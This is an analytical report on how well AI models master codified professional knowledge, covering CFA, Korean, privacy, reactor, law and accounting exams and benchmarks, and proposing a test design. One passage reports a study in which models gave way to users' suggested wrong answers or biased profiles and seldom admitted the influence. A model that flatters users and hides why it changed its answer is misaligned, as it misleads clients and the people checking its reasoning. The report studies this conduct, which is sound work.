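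| Model | Level II ethics (24 questions) | Rest of Level II (152) | Level III performance measurement (12) | Rest of Level III (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 38 | 5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 47 | 4 | 41 |
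| ChatGPT | 13 | 78 | 9 | 54 |

Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions at Level II, scoring 54%. With two more errors, each would have fallen below the topic minimum and failed the level. GPT-4, a much older model, missed only six. Outside ethics, the error rate at Level II fell from 36% for the three older models to 7% for the six reasoning models, but in ethics it fell only from 38% to 28%.

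Ignorance of the ethical standards probably doesn't explain the ethics errors at Level II. Level I tests the same code of conduct in short questions, and Grok 4 missed only 12% of the ethics items there, against 46% at Level II. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 23% at Level I, so it may have had some gaps in its knowledge of the code. But both models did far worse when they had to apply the standards to a long case.

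A model may know a rule and still weigh the facts differently from the examiners, as GPT-5 did on a question about two analysts who sold a financial model. It named the relevant standards but objected that the analysts had disclosed the sale only after accepting the buyer's offer. Whether a disclosure came soon enough is a matter of judgement, which the curriculum is also supposed to codify.

The cluster of errors in performance measurement is harder to explain. GPT-5 missed nine of the 12 questions. Someone guessing at random would miss at least nine about 39% of the time. The reasoning models missed 57% of these questions and the older models missed 50%, although the reasoning models did much better on the rest of Level III.

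In one of these questions, an analyst checks whether a benchmark, the index against which a client judges a fund manager, suits the fund. GPT-5 counted it as a bad sign that the benchmark had been much riskier than the fund over the past month. According to the answer key, a gap over one month means little, because an active manager sometimes takes less risk than the benchmark and sometimes more. GPT-5 applied the principle that the two should carry similar risk, but it either lacked the knowledge that the comparison needs a longer period or missed the words "over the past month".

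Some of the Level III answer keys may be wrong, since the questions come from a commercial exam preparation company. In a written question on private equity, the answer key starts from a total return of $240 million without showing how it was calculated. The case describes $500 million of proceeds on $200 million of capital, with fees of 2% a year for ten years. That leaves $260 million, the figure GPT-5 used. GPT-5 also calculated the investors' minimum return differently from the answer key, so its final answer would not have matched even if the key had started from $260 million.

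When stronger models do no better than weaker ones on a topic, its answer keys are worth checking. But 12 questions in sets of four come from only three cases, so a misreading or a bad key in one case could affect a third of the topic's questions. The counts by topic don't show whether the models missed the same questions.

### What a perfect short section proves

All six reasoning models answered every Level II question in economics and quantitative methods correctly. But each topic had only 12 questions, so a model could get a perfect score and still have large gaps in its knowledge of the topic.

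If a model's true error rate in a topic is p and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors in n questions is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 12 questions, p is 22%, so a model that gets more than one question in five wrong could still get a perfect score on the section by chance.

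| Questions, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for 43 questions corresponds to quantitative methods at Level I, where five of the six reasoning models made no errors. To show an error rate below 1% in each of the ten CFA topics, a model would have to answer nearly 3,000 questions without a mistake.

Even these limits are too optimistic for item sets. At the extreme, if a model always gets all four questions about a case right or all four wrong, 12 questions give only as much information as three independent ones, and the limit rises to 63%. The real limit lies between 22% and 63%. Good results in related topics and at Level I make the high end unlikely, but the 12 questions alone don't show this.

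### Korean licensing exams

Unlike law, finance and medicine are much the same from one country to another, and people have written about them at length in English. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, assembled 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences and graded models by rules close to the official ones. Most of the licences require at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%.

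Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning passed 12 of the 14 exams, more than any other model. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher average (78.1% against 77.7%) but passed only ten. No model passed the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, or the one for public accountants, although Claude averaged 78.9% on the accountancy questions. Three other models failed the pharmacists' exam despite scoring above 85%, because they missed the minimum in its law subject.

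The Korean language doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. On medical subjects, the models scored about as well on the Korean licensing questions as on MMLU questions translated into Korean. On law, they did much worse on the licensing questions than on the translated ones, which are about American law. The licensing questions may also be harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of jurisdiction.

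Extended reasoning raised Claude's score on the accountancy questions from 68.3% to 78.9%, but its score on the judicial scrivener questions fell from 55.6% to 50.0%, which could be due to chance. Reasoning helps a model complete a calculation, but it cannot supply a provision of Korean property law that the model never learned.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, looked for missing knowledge more directly by having GPT-5.4 classify 5,808 wrong answers by cause. The answers came from three Korean models, on questions from Hong and colleagues' two benchmarks and a third Korean one. On questions that needed only recall, the main cause was missing or false knowledge in 70% of cases. On questions that required applying a rule to a case, missing knowledge and faulty application were about equally common. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI classified the answers, but gaps in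 knowledge evidently caused a large share of these models' errors.

Newer models score higher on the licensing benchmark. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) gives scores for eight open-weight models, ranging from 66.6% to 80.5%, with the Korean model A.X K2 in first place. In July 2025 the best open-weight model scored 71.3%, though the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable because Hong and colleagues planned to replace the questions every year. The best open models still miss about a fifth of the questions. The report does not include closed models or break the scores down by licence, so it does not show whether any current model would pass the judicial scrivener exam.

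The models' knowledge looks much more secure on Korea's medical licensing exams. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applied the official minimum score for each section to the 2022 and 2023 exams, and all five closed models passed both. On the 2023 exam, though, GPT-5 mini scored 70% in the 20-question opening section, compared with about 95% in the last three sessions.

Scores are far lower in *KMMMU* (2026), which uses Korean exam questions with images. The highest score on one set of the questions was 52.4%, by Gemini 3 Pro. The paper reports that models often failed to recall local knowledge or did not know a field's standards. However, they also had to interpret the images, so the score is a poor measure of codified knowledge alone.

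### US state privacy law

Gaps can also appear within one country and one language. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten models official sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies privacy specialists. On the exam in US privacy law, GPT-5 answered 84 of 90 questions correctly (93.3%).

The ten models did worst on state privacy law, one of the exam's five topics. They averaged 66% on it, compared with 84% on the whole exam and 95% on workplace privacy. The best models answered 11 of the 14 state-law questions correctly, and every model scored lower on this topic than on the exam as a whole. This fits the idea that models know federal law better than the laws of individual states.

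However, 14 questions are too few to establish the size of the gap. A score of 11 out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 52% to 92%, and because all ten models answered the same 14 questions, a few unusually hard ones would have lowered every score. The published counts are also inconsistent, because GPT-5's correct answers by topic add up to only 78, six short of its reported total. Those six could include all three of the state-law questions it appears to have failed. The models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

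### Reactor operation

Material on running nuclear reactors is scarce because much of it is in manuals and procedures that companies keep private. Hwang and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B extra training and official handbooks, which raised the number of reactor exam papers it passed from none to eight out of 14.

The improved model's average of 79.8% may hide a gap in its knowledge. On the March 2015 exam for boiling-water reactors, the original model scored 48.0%, close to its average for that type of reactor. After the training, and with the handbooks, it scored 68.0%, more than 11 points below its new average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the practice questions covered that exam's content poorly, since a hard exam should have lowered the original score too. The inference is plausible, but an exam has only about 50 questions and a margin of error of about 11 points, and they singled this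 one out after seeing the results.

The exam also leaves out the rules, technical specifications and emergency procedures of particular plants. It covers general engineering, and operators must pass other tests on the plant-specific material. Hwang and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models.

### Rules that change after training

A model's training data end at a certain date, but legislatures and professional bodies continue to revise their rules. The model can also get a change made before that date wrong, because most of the training text will describe the old rule. Suppose a legislature shortens a filing deadline from 60 days to 30 days one month before the developers collect their data. The training data may include the amendment, but the model may still answer "60 days" because years of older guides and court decisions give that figure.

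The 2024 revision of the CFA curriculum moved basic calculations into preparatory reading and substantially rewrote topics such as corporate finance and fixed income. In Patel and colleagues' papers, 22% of Level I questions require a calculation, compared with 42% in the mocks from 2023.

The rewriting does not seem to have hurt the reasoning models' performance. Together they missed 3.6% of the Level I questions in corporate finance and fixed income, and 3.5% in the other topics, excluding ethics. This is only a mild test, because the revision changed what candidates must study more than it changed the underlying facts, and a bond formula from the 2023 curriculum still gives the right price.

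New exams give indirect evidence of how much a model loses by missing recent changes. DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well on the 2026 Japanese medical exam as on older papers, so few of the 2026 questions can have depended on changes it had missed. A model would probably lose more marks after two years in use, or in a field such as tax, where rates and thresholds can change every year.

An old benchmark can produce the opposite error, in which answers that are correct under current law are scored as wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore kept only the latest exam for each technical qualification in their other benchmark.

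A direct test would ask a model about rules that have changed and check whether it applies the old version or the one in force, first from memory and then with a search engine. None of the CFA, Korean and privacy studies did this. The privacy exam comes closest in subject, because its makers update it as regulations change. But Witherspoon and colleagues gave the models no search tools and did not separate recent laws from older ones, so the low scores on state law could be due to the laws being obscure, recent or both.

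Search should help with recent changes, but it does not guarantee that a model will find the current rules. Old guides stay online, and a model that is confident in an outdated deadline may answer without searching.

### Whether looking a rule up counts as mastery

Professionals look things up all the time. A tax adviser would be careless to rely on memory for this year's thresholds, and checking them does not mean she has failed to master tax law. On this view, testing models without reference material has little to do with competent work, and a model should get credit for answers it finds in the statutes.

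The opposing argument is that people can only look up what they know to look for. A lawyer who has never heard of a limitation period, the time within which a client must sue, will not search for it and may let it expire. Professionals also use what they remember to spot search results that look wrong. If a model has to look up every rule, its success may depend more on the quality of the sources it searches than on what it has learned.

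Part of this disagreement is empirical, since it depends on how far reference material closes the gap. Hwang and colleagues measured this on the reactor exam.

| Gemma 4 31B | Without handbooks | With handbooks | Papers passed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 51.9% | 62.3% | 0 and 0 of 14 |
| After extra training | 75.6% | 79.8% | 4 and 8 of 14 |

Access to the handbooks alone raised the model's score by about ten points but produced no passes, while training on practice questions alone raised it by almost 24 points. (Dividing the handbooks by section instead of into passages of equal length raised the untrained model's score to 64.6%, still without a pass.) Once the model had been trained, the handbooks added only about four points, apparently because it had already learned some of what they contain.

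The look-up method was crude, however. A program chose four passages by matching their words with those in the question and answer options, and it supplied only text. On questions that included a diagram, the untrained model scored almost nine points lower with the passages than without them. A model that chose its own searches and could read the diagrams in the handbooks might gain much more.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of finding the right passage by giving models the required knowledge directly. They took Korean exam questions and wrote new ones that depend on the same facts and rules but make them harder to apply. Some require the candidate to judge whether a case meets a rule's condition, and others to choose between two rules that could plausibly govern the case. AI models and people checked the new questions, and 287 remained.

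Faulty application accounted for 37.3% of three Korean models' errors on the original questions and 76.9% on the new ones. Across the eight models tested, failures persisted even when the prompt contained the necessary knowledge. The researchers had deliberately kept questions that a weaker model got wrong, so these shares do not describe an ordinary exam, but they do show that having the rule is often not enough. Similarly, the 2024 CFA study found that textbook passages helped Llama 3 much less at Level II than at Level I.

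Looking up a rule can therefore supply a missing fact, and it is part of doing the job properly when rules change often. It helps much less when a model cannot tell which rule applies. Under the definition of mastery used here, a model that finds the current rule and applies it correctly should get credit, provided the claim of mastery covers the model together with its sources. A test that allows lookup must also prevent the model from finding the exam question and its answer online.

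Patel and colleagues tested their models without reference material, so their results reflect what the models had learned. Search might have prevented some of the errors, but probably not the one in GPT-5's answer about the two analysts, because that answer already named the standards that applied.

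## Whether exam success carries over to written answers and professional work

A multiple-choice question states what the candidate must decide and lists the possible answers. In a written exam, candidates have to work out which rules matter, and at work they often have to find the facts as well. The high scores on the written part of CFA Level III suggest that the best models can answer questions without being given options, but those questions require only short answers, and an AI model marked them. Law exams are a harder test because some include long written papers marked by qualified lawyers.

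### Indian law exams in two formats

Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, gave models 6,218 multiple-choice questions from four Indian exams, two for admission to law courses and two for recruiting judges in Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past years' top candidates on all four. On the Delhi Judicial Services exam, for example, it averaged 182.5 points out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top candidates.

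The researchers then had Gemini and two other models answer three written papers from the 2023 exam for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five Advocates-on-Record marked the models' answers alongside those of that year's top candidate, without knowing which were which. The table gives the average of their marks.

| Written paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate | Lowest and highest mark for the candidate |
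|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 | 69 and 98 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69 and 78.5 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 | 73 and 76 |

All five graders gave Gemini a lower total than the candidate, by 9 to 50 marks. Gemini did about as well as the candidate only in ethics, where three of the five scored it slightly higher. On the leading cases paper, four graders gave the candidate at least 12 more marks and one gave equal marks, though Juvekar and colleagues call the result a statistical tie. DeepSeek R1 finished even further behind on the written papers, by 59 marks, although it had come within a point of the top candidates on one of the exams for judges.

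The graders complained that the models left out decisive precedents, mentioned famous cases without explaining why they mattered, and padded their answers with general statements. In a trial run of the exam's fourth paper, on drafting court documents, an examiner called Gemini's draft "not evaluable" because it broke the court's format rules. The researchers left that paper out of the scores.

Differences other than format may explain part of the contrast between the two exams. The written exam is for lawyers with at least four years' practice, so its questions are probably harder than those for law school applicants. Gemini was also compared with the year's best candidate, and a lawyer could do worse than that candidate and still pass. The graders may also have guessed which answers were human. They saw the same candidate's answers three times, once beside each model's, and some of the models'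 answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record".

### Thai bar essays

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, disguised the models' answers better. They set a mock bar exam in Thailand for 42 people preparing for the real one and mixed in answers from eight models, copied into the same answer booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from models. They had written the three questions for the study, so the questions could not have been in the models' training data.

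Each question was worth ten points, and the conventional pass mark for a paper of this length is 15.

| Examinee | Partnership debts | Directors' authority | Shareholders' meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Average of the other five models | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Average of the 42 people | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

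Three of the eight models passed, as did 15 of the 42 people. (The paper's text counts only two models, but its score table has three above the pass mark.) The best human scored 21, one point more than the best models. The leading models did respectably, but their results were far from the near-perfect scores in the same year on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam.

Three questions cover very little of a civil code. The first depended on the difference between rules that bind partners among themselves and rules that make them liable to outsiders. Gemini scored 9 on it and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 2, so GPT-5.4 Pro might have failed an exam with another question of that kind. Each model also answered only once. The people wrote by hand under a time limit, which favoured the models in one respect.

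### How far markers agree

Disagreement between graders adds uncertainty. In the Indian study, one grader gave the top candidate's paper on practice and procedure 69 marks and another gave it 98. That 29-mark difference is more than twice the average gap between the candidate and Gemini on that paper.

In the Thai study, one examiner marked all 50 answers to each question, and then all three examiners marked the same 15 answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the examiners' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.36 overall. The examiners agreed well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75, and nearly all the disagreement was on the question about directors' authority.

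Several candidates reached the right conclusion on that question without naming the section of the code that decides it, an exception protecting outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. One such answer received 1 point from the first examiner, 7 from the second and 8 from the third. The official marking rules allow 0–1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify a score for an answer that omits the decisive section. A six-point difference on one question can lower a total from 20 to 14, which changes a pass to a fail.

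Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked the same 15 answers, using the same marking rules and model answers as the examiners. They agreed with each other more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77, but only because they all gave middling to fairly high marks on the disputed question. On the two questions where the examiners agreed, the AI markers agreed no better than the examiners did. In an extended test of 26 models, 22 marked the disputed answers much as the two lenient examiners had, and none consistently took the strict view.

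This kind of consistency can hide a shared bias. The strict examiner's view was arguably better for judging mastery, because a candidate who never names the deciding rule may not know it. An AI marker that gives such answers 6 or 7 points could then overstate how much codified knowledge a model has. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on three disputed answers.

Some smaller models also marked oddly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers a score of either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments.

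In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a Polish open model, on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates draft a judgment on a set of facts. The models' multiple-choice scores were satisfactory, but all three failed the written part. The study also used AI markers, whose assessments often differed from those of the official exam committee.

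The researchers had tuned their system on five earlier exams, with satisfactory results, before it failed the real one. They also gave it a search engine for statutes, official commentary and past rulings, so it did not fail for lack of reference material. Karp and colleagues attribute the failure to invented content, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argument. The models are from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would write.

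The Thai and Polish findings are compatible. In Thailand, AI markers gave scores close to the examiners' when the marking rules determined the score. Marking a judgment in a contract dispute requires more discretion, and a reference answer helps less when lawyers can argue the same case well in different ways. AI marking is therefore easier to trust for short answers with a detailed rubric, like those at CFA Level III, than for long legal writing.

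### The twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), published by Mercor in October, claims that AI models now far outperform the average accountant. Mercor, which created a test of accounting work called APEX-Accounting, hired 12 licensed junior accountants to complete simplified versions of tasks from the test. They averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

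Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on each of its 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton limits the conclusion to medium-length, well-defined tasks, on which the leading models were faster and more accurate than the best of the 12.

The published comparison covers only four tasks. Repeating each one shows that Claude can do those four reliably, but adds little evidence about other accounting tasks. By the formula used earlier for perfect scores on short sections, a model that completes four randomly chosen tasks without a mistake could still fail on as many as 53% of such tasks.

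The accountants' average is also surprisingly low for licensed people doing well-defined work in their own field. The tasks may have been unlike their usual jobs, or the accountants may have lost marks for omissions that a colleague would have caught. They had all passed the licensing exams, so passing did not guarantee success on the tasks for humans either.

On the full test, however, the best model met an average of 56.4% of the marking criteria, according to *APEX-Accounting* (2026), published in July. On 58% of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct result in any attempt. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The tasks require a model to find the right files, apply accounting rules to their contents and carry the results through many steps to the final accounts.

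Newer models might explain part of the difference between 56% and 100%, because the two sets of results are about three months apart. But simplifying the tasks must have contributed too, and Barton does not present the 100% as a score on the original test.

### Partial credit and finished work

A model can earn a high score for partial credit even when little of its work is usable. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared models' answers to 615 open-ended questions on business cases with instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the credit and GPT-5.4 earned 87.2%, but both did much worse when an answer had to meet every criterion. A model with an 88% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten only 28% of the time.

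*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap for 12 models recording transactions in crypto-assets. Their average scores were between 72% and 77%, but on about half of the tasks a typical model failed to produce a fully correct answer in three attempts. The models usually got the amount right, and whether it was an increase or a decrease, but entered it under the wrong heading in the accounts. Such an entry would earn most of the marks even though it left the accounts wrong.

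A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many long documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies and checked 77,272 financial claims in them against official filings. The filings contradicted 1.2–1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

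The average memo made about 54 claims. If errors had occurred independently at those rates, about 47–62% of the memos would have contained at least one, so the errors must have clustered in some memos. That doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which memos those are. Luo and colleagues sorted the errors into confusions of time, unit, context and concept. An analyst who gives last year's revenue as this year's has made an error of time, but she may still know what revenue is.

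The memo study's main figures do not include a human error rate, although professionals make mistakes in reports too. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with professionals on investment research reports. One research firm's professionals wrote more comprehensive and coherent reports than the AI agents, with deeper analysis but no better assumptions. An AI judge gave these ratings, so the doubts about AI markers apply. The forecasts are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare them with the company's later results. The professionals predicted earnings per share much better than the AI agents did, but revenue somewhat worse.

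### The argument from unwritten knowledge

In October 2026, CFA Institute's blog published a response to the exam results, *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?* (Kanokogi, 2026). Kanokogi accepts the findings of Patel and colleagues and goes further, writing, "Whatever we have managed to write down, AI has now mastered." But he argues that the important part of the job is what nobody has written down. He says that passing all three levels of the CFA exams did not make him a good analyst, and that his judgement came later, from painful mistakes in the market and from working with good investors.

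He thinks an analyst's value increasingly lies in knowing where to look, what to doubt and whether AI analysis is good enough to act on. AI agents can process financial information quickly, but he warns that they may overlook inconsistent assumptions, industry-specific signals, or management claims that an experienced analyst would question.

The first half of this argument overstates what models have mastered. Weak results on state privacy law and reactor operation show that some models have not mastered everything that people have written down, and even strong models can change their answers when a question is reworded. The second half treats some written knowledge as unwritten. For example, a valuation might assume that a factory's sales will triple while the company never spends anything on new machines. Valuation textbooks cover this kind of inconsistency, so an agent that misses it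 has failed to apply codified knowledge. Doubting a chief executive because of the way he answers a question is a better example of tacit knowledge.

Kanokogi's article also describes AI as sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. This would be a serious fault in an analyst, whose job includes telling clients things they do not want to hear. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, measured sycophancy on questions about companies' financial filings. After a model answered, they told it that it was wrong, sometimes also suggesting an incorrect answer. In a separate test, they gave the model an invented profile of a user whose beliefs and preferences favoured an incorrect answer. The table gives the share of correct answers on one of their two sets of questions.

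| Model | No pressure | User disagrees | User suggests a wrong answer | Profile favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Zhao and colleagues call the effect of open disagreement low to modest. This fits GPT-5.2, which did not give way at all, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost 20 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The profiles did much more damage, and the models seldom mentioned that the profile had influenced them. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which mentioned it most often of the eight models tested, did so in only about half of the cases.

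The researchers wrote each profile to contradict the correct answer, so these figures show how models respond to a deliberate attack more than to an ordinary client. The effect also depends on the task. On a second set of questions, which required models to search the filings themselves, the profiles left Claude Opus 4.5's score almost unchanged at 66%. Having another model remove biased information beforehand recovered part of the loss, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score on the first set from 24% to 61%. The study did not compare the models with human analysts, who may also shade their conclusions to please a client.

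Sycophancy is one of several signs that models' investment judgements are unstable. A CFA Institute study of nine OpenAI models found that the way a prompt was framed changed some of their investment assessments, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores*. In research that Klement (2026) describes in *Flippin’ heck*, Gemini 3.1 Flash changed its recommendation to buy, hold or sell a share in about one run in ten, even though the material was identical. CFA Institute (2026) had already warned in February that these models' capability was growing faster than their reliability.

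Scores on work tasks may be rising as quickly as exam scores did. On Mercor's simplified accounting tasks, GPT-4o scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and several models now score at or near 100%. If scores on the full tasks rise in the same way, an argument based on today's failures will soon be out of date.

This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that models will stay at the level of exam questions, but weaker against Kanokogi, because Mercor's tasks are well defined and have answers that a marker can check. Nobody can yet do the same for an analyst's decision to distrust a chief executive, and the value of that decision may take years to appear. Barton also points out that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics even though benchmark results have soared, and rising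 scores alone cannot explain why.

### Four causes of failure at work

Only some failures at work count against the claim that models have mastered codified knowledge. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance, and an AI agent records the whole sum as a January expense instead of $1,000 a month. The agent may lack the rule that spreads the cost over the year, which would be a gap in codified knowledge. It may have the rule but fail to open the file with the policy's dates, which is weak use of tools. It may read the dates correctly but lose track of them 40 steps later because the task is long. Or the documents may wrongly describe the policy as lasting a month, and the agent may lack the tacit knowledge that would lead an accountant who knew the client to suspect a mistake.

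The accounts are equally wrong in all four cases, but only the first error comes from a gap in codified knowledge. An agent can also fall short of mastery by misapplying a rule it knows, for example by recording the full cost in January even though it has the policy's dates.

In several of these studies, models failed to apply codified knowledge correctly. The models in *Crypto Accounting Bench* chose the wrong heading for a transaction, a choice that accounting rules govern. In India, models omitted the precedent that controlled a case, and in Thailand most of them applied only one side of the distinction between partners' duties to each other and to outsiders. These results don't show whether the models had never learned the rules or had failed to see that the rules applied, but either fault counts against mastery.

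Tool use seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect. *APEX-Accounting* found few faulty tool calls, and the best models could often retrieve the right inputs. They went wrong afterwards by calculating from the wrong basis, misjudging who had to authorise something, or dropping a correct intermediate result before giving the final answer. The first two errors may come from misapplying rules. The third looks like a problem with the length of the task, since the model had already done that part of the work correctly.

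The memos show the effect of length most clearly. An error in one or two claims out of a hundred is compatible with excellent knowledge of finance, but a fund manager who relies on a whole memo may care more about the one false claim. Models also did very well on the shorter, simplified versions of the accounting tasks, which suggests that length matters. But simplifying a task can remove a difficult rule as well as some steps, so that comparison cannot separate the two causes.

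Tacit knowledge is the hardest cause to identify, partly because researchers tend to attribute to it whatever the other causes don't explain. A lack of it does explain some of the Indian graders' complaints, such as those about tone and about poor choices of which points deserve space. It probably doesn't explain Gemini's unusable court draft, because the court's format follows strict templates, which are as codified as any rule of law. A model given the templates might have followed them.

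Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study had answered most of the questions correctly before they saw the user's profile, so they did not lack the knowledge. But a client who reveals what he hopes to hear is only putting the question in a particular way, and a model that has mastered the material should still answer it correctly. If it instead reports a figure that the filings contradict, it has failed to apply what it knows. If it changes its recommendation because the client dislikes risk, and says that this is why, it may only be giving suitable advice.

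Benchmarks of professional work rarely report how many failures come from each of these causes. A score of 56% on accounting tasks therefore does not show how much accounting a model knows. A model with that score could know nearly all of the written rules and still be unable to close a company's books without supervision.

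## What a test of mastery would look like and what saturated exams are still good for

A test of mastery has to rule out other explanations for a model's results one at a time, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the rules and can fail at professional work despite knowing them. None of the studies so far does this for a whole syllabus, but most parts of such a test already appear in one study or another. CFA Level I is a convenient syllabus for such a test because its learning outcomes are public and the best models already score above 95% on mock papers.

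### Building the test for CFA Level I

The test's makers draw learning outcomes at random from each of the ten topics and write the same number of items for each topic, whatever its weight in the real exam. A high total then cannot hide ignorance of a small topic such as derivatives. Drawing at random also stops the writers from favouring outcomes that are easy to write questions about. The makers must also keep items that current models get right. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that models got wrong, which suits a search for weaknesses, but a test filtered this way cannot estimate how much of a syllabus a model knows.

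Charterholders then write the items after the model's release, using new facts and no question banks, so leaked answers cannot explain a good result. If half the writers have never worked on CFA questions, comparing the model's scores on the two groups' items would also show how much it gains from familiarity with the exam's style. Each item should test a single rule, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. Kelly and colleagues limited each of their first questions to one skill for a similar reason.

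A test of mastery would present every item with answer options, without them, and in a different wording. If a model scores well on every version, elimination, clues in the options and familiar phrasing can't explain its score.

Another kind of question changes a fact so that the familiar rule no longer applies. Suppose a company writes down the value of its unsold goods, and their value recovers the next year. International accounting standards require the company to reverse the write-down, up to the original cost, but US standards prohibit this. A model that has only learned to associate "inventory" and "recovery" with a reversal will give the same answer under both. The test needs similar numbers of cases where the familiar rule applies and where it doesn't, because otherwise a model could score well by always assuming that it doesn't.

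A group of charterholders should also answer a sample of questions in each form. If their scores fall as much as the model's when the answer options are removed, the new form is probably just harder.

To check the answer key, two experts answer each item without seeing the key, and a third settles any disagreement before a model takes the test. Afterwards, experts review the items the model missed and a random sample of those it got right, because corrections to the missed items alone could only raise the score.

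Finally, the model answers each form several times in separate conversations, which shows whether a right answer was lucky or a wrong one was a slip. The test's makers have to decide beforehand how to combine these answers. With four forms and three attempts at each, an item produces 12 answers. If slips were independent, a model that gets 99.9% of single answers right would make at least one slip on about 1.2% of the items. Counting a form as correct when at least two of its three attempts are right measures knowledge better, and requiring all 12 answers to be right gives a separate measure of reliability.

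### How many items each topic needs

A model must answer 299 items on a topic without an error to establish with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below 1%, by the formula used earlier for perfect scores on short sections. Different forms of the same item don't count as extra items, because a model that lacks the rule they test will tend to fail them all. Testing ten topics therefore takes 2,990 separate items.

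But a test that allows no errors would reject almost every good model. A model that is wrong on one item in 1,000 would pass a single topic 74% of the time and all ten only 5% of the time. Allowing a few errors solves this problem but requires more items.

| Errors allowed per topic | Items per topic | Items for ten topics | Chance that a model with a 0.1% error rate passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
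| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 92% |

Each row gives the same guarantee about a topic. Testing ten topics doesn't require a stricter confidence level in each, because the model has to pass them all. A model with an error rate of 1% or more in any topic has at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test.

The largest version would take a lot of work but is feasible. If each item took two hours to write and check, 7,730 items would take about 15,500 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for each of 100 people. More than 100 charterholders already write questions for the CFA exam. The model would have to give nearly 93,000 answers, which a computer can collect without supervision.

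A 1% limit may also be too strict for any current model. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 2.4% of the Level I mock questions. If those errors were all real and its error rate were the same in every topic, its chance of answering 299 items without a mistake would be less than 1 in 1,000. Most charterholders would probably fail too. If the model makes no errors, a 5% limit needs only 59 items per topic, or 590 in total, which is close to the 540 that Patel and colleagues used.

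### Saving items with adaptive testing

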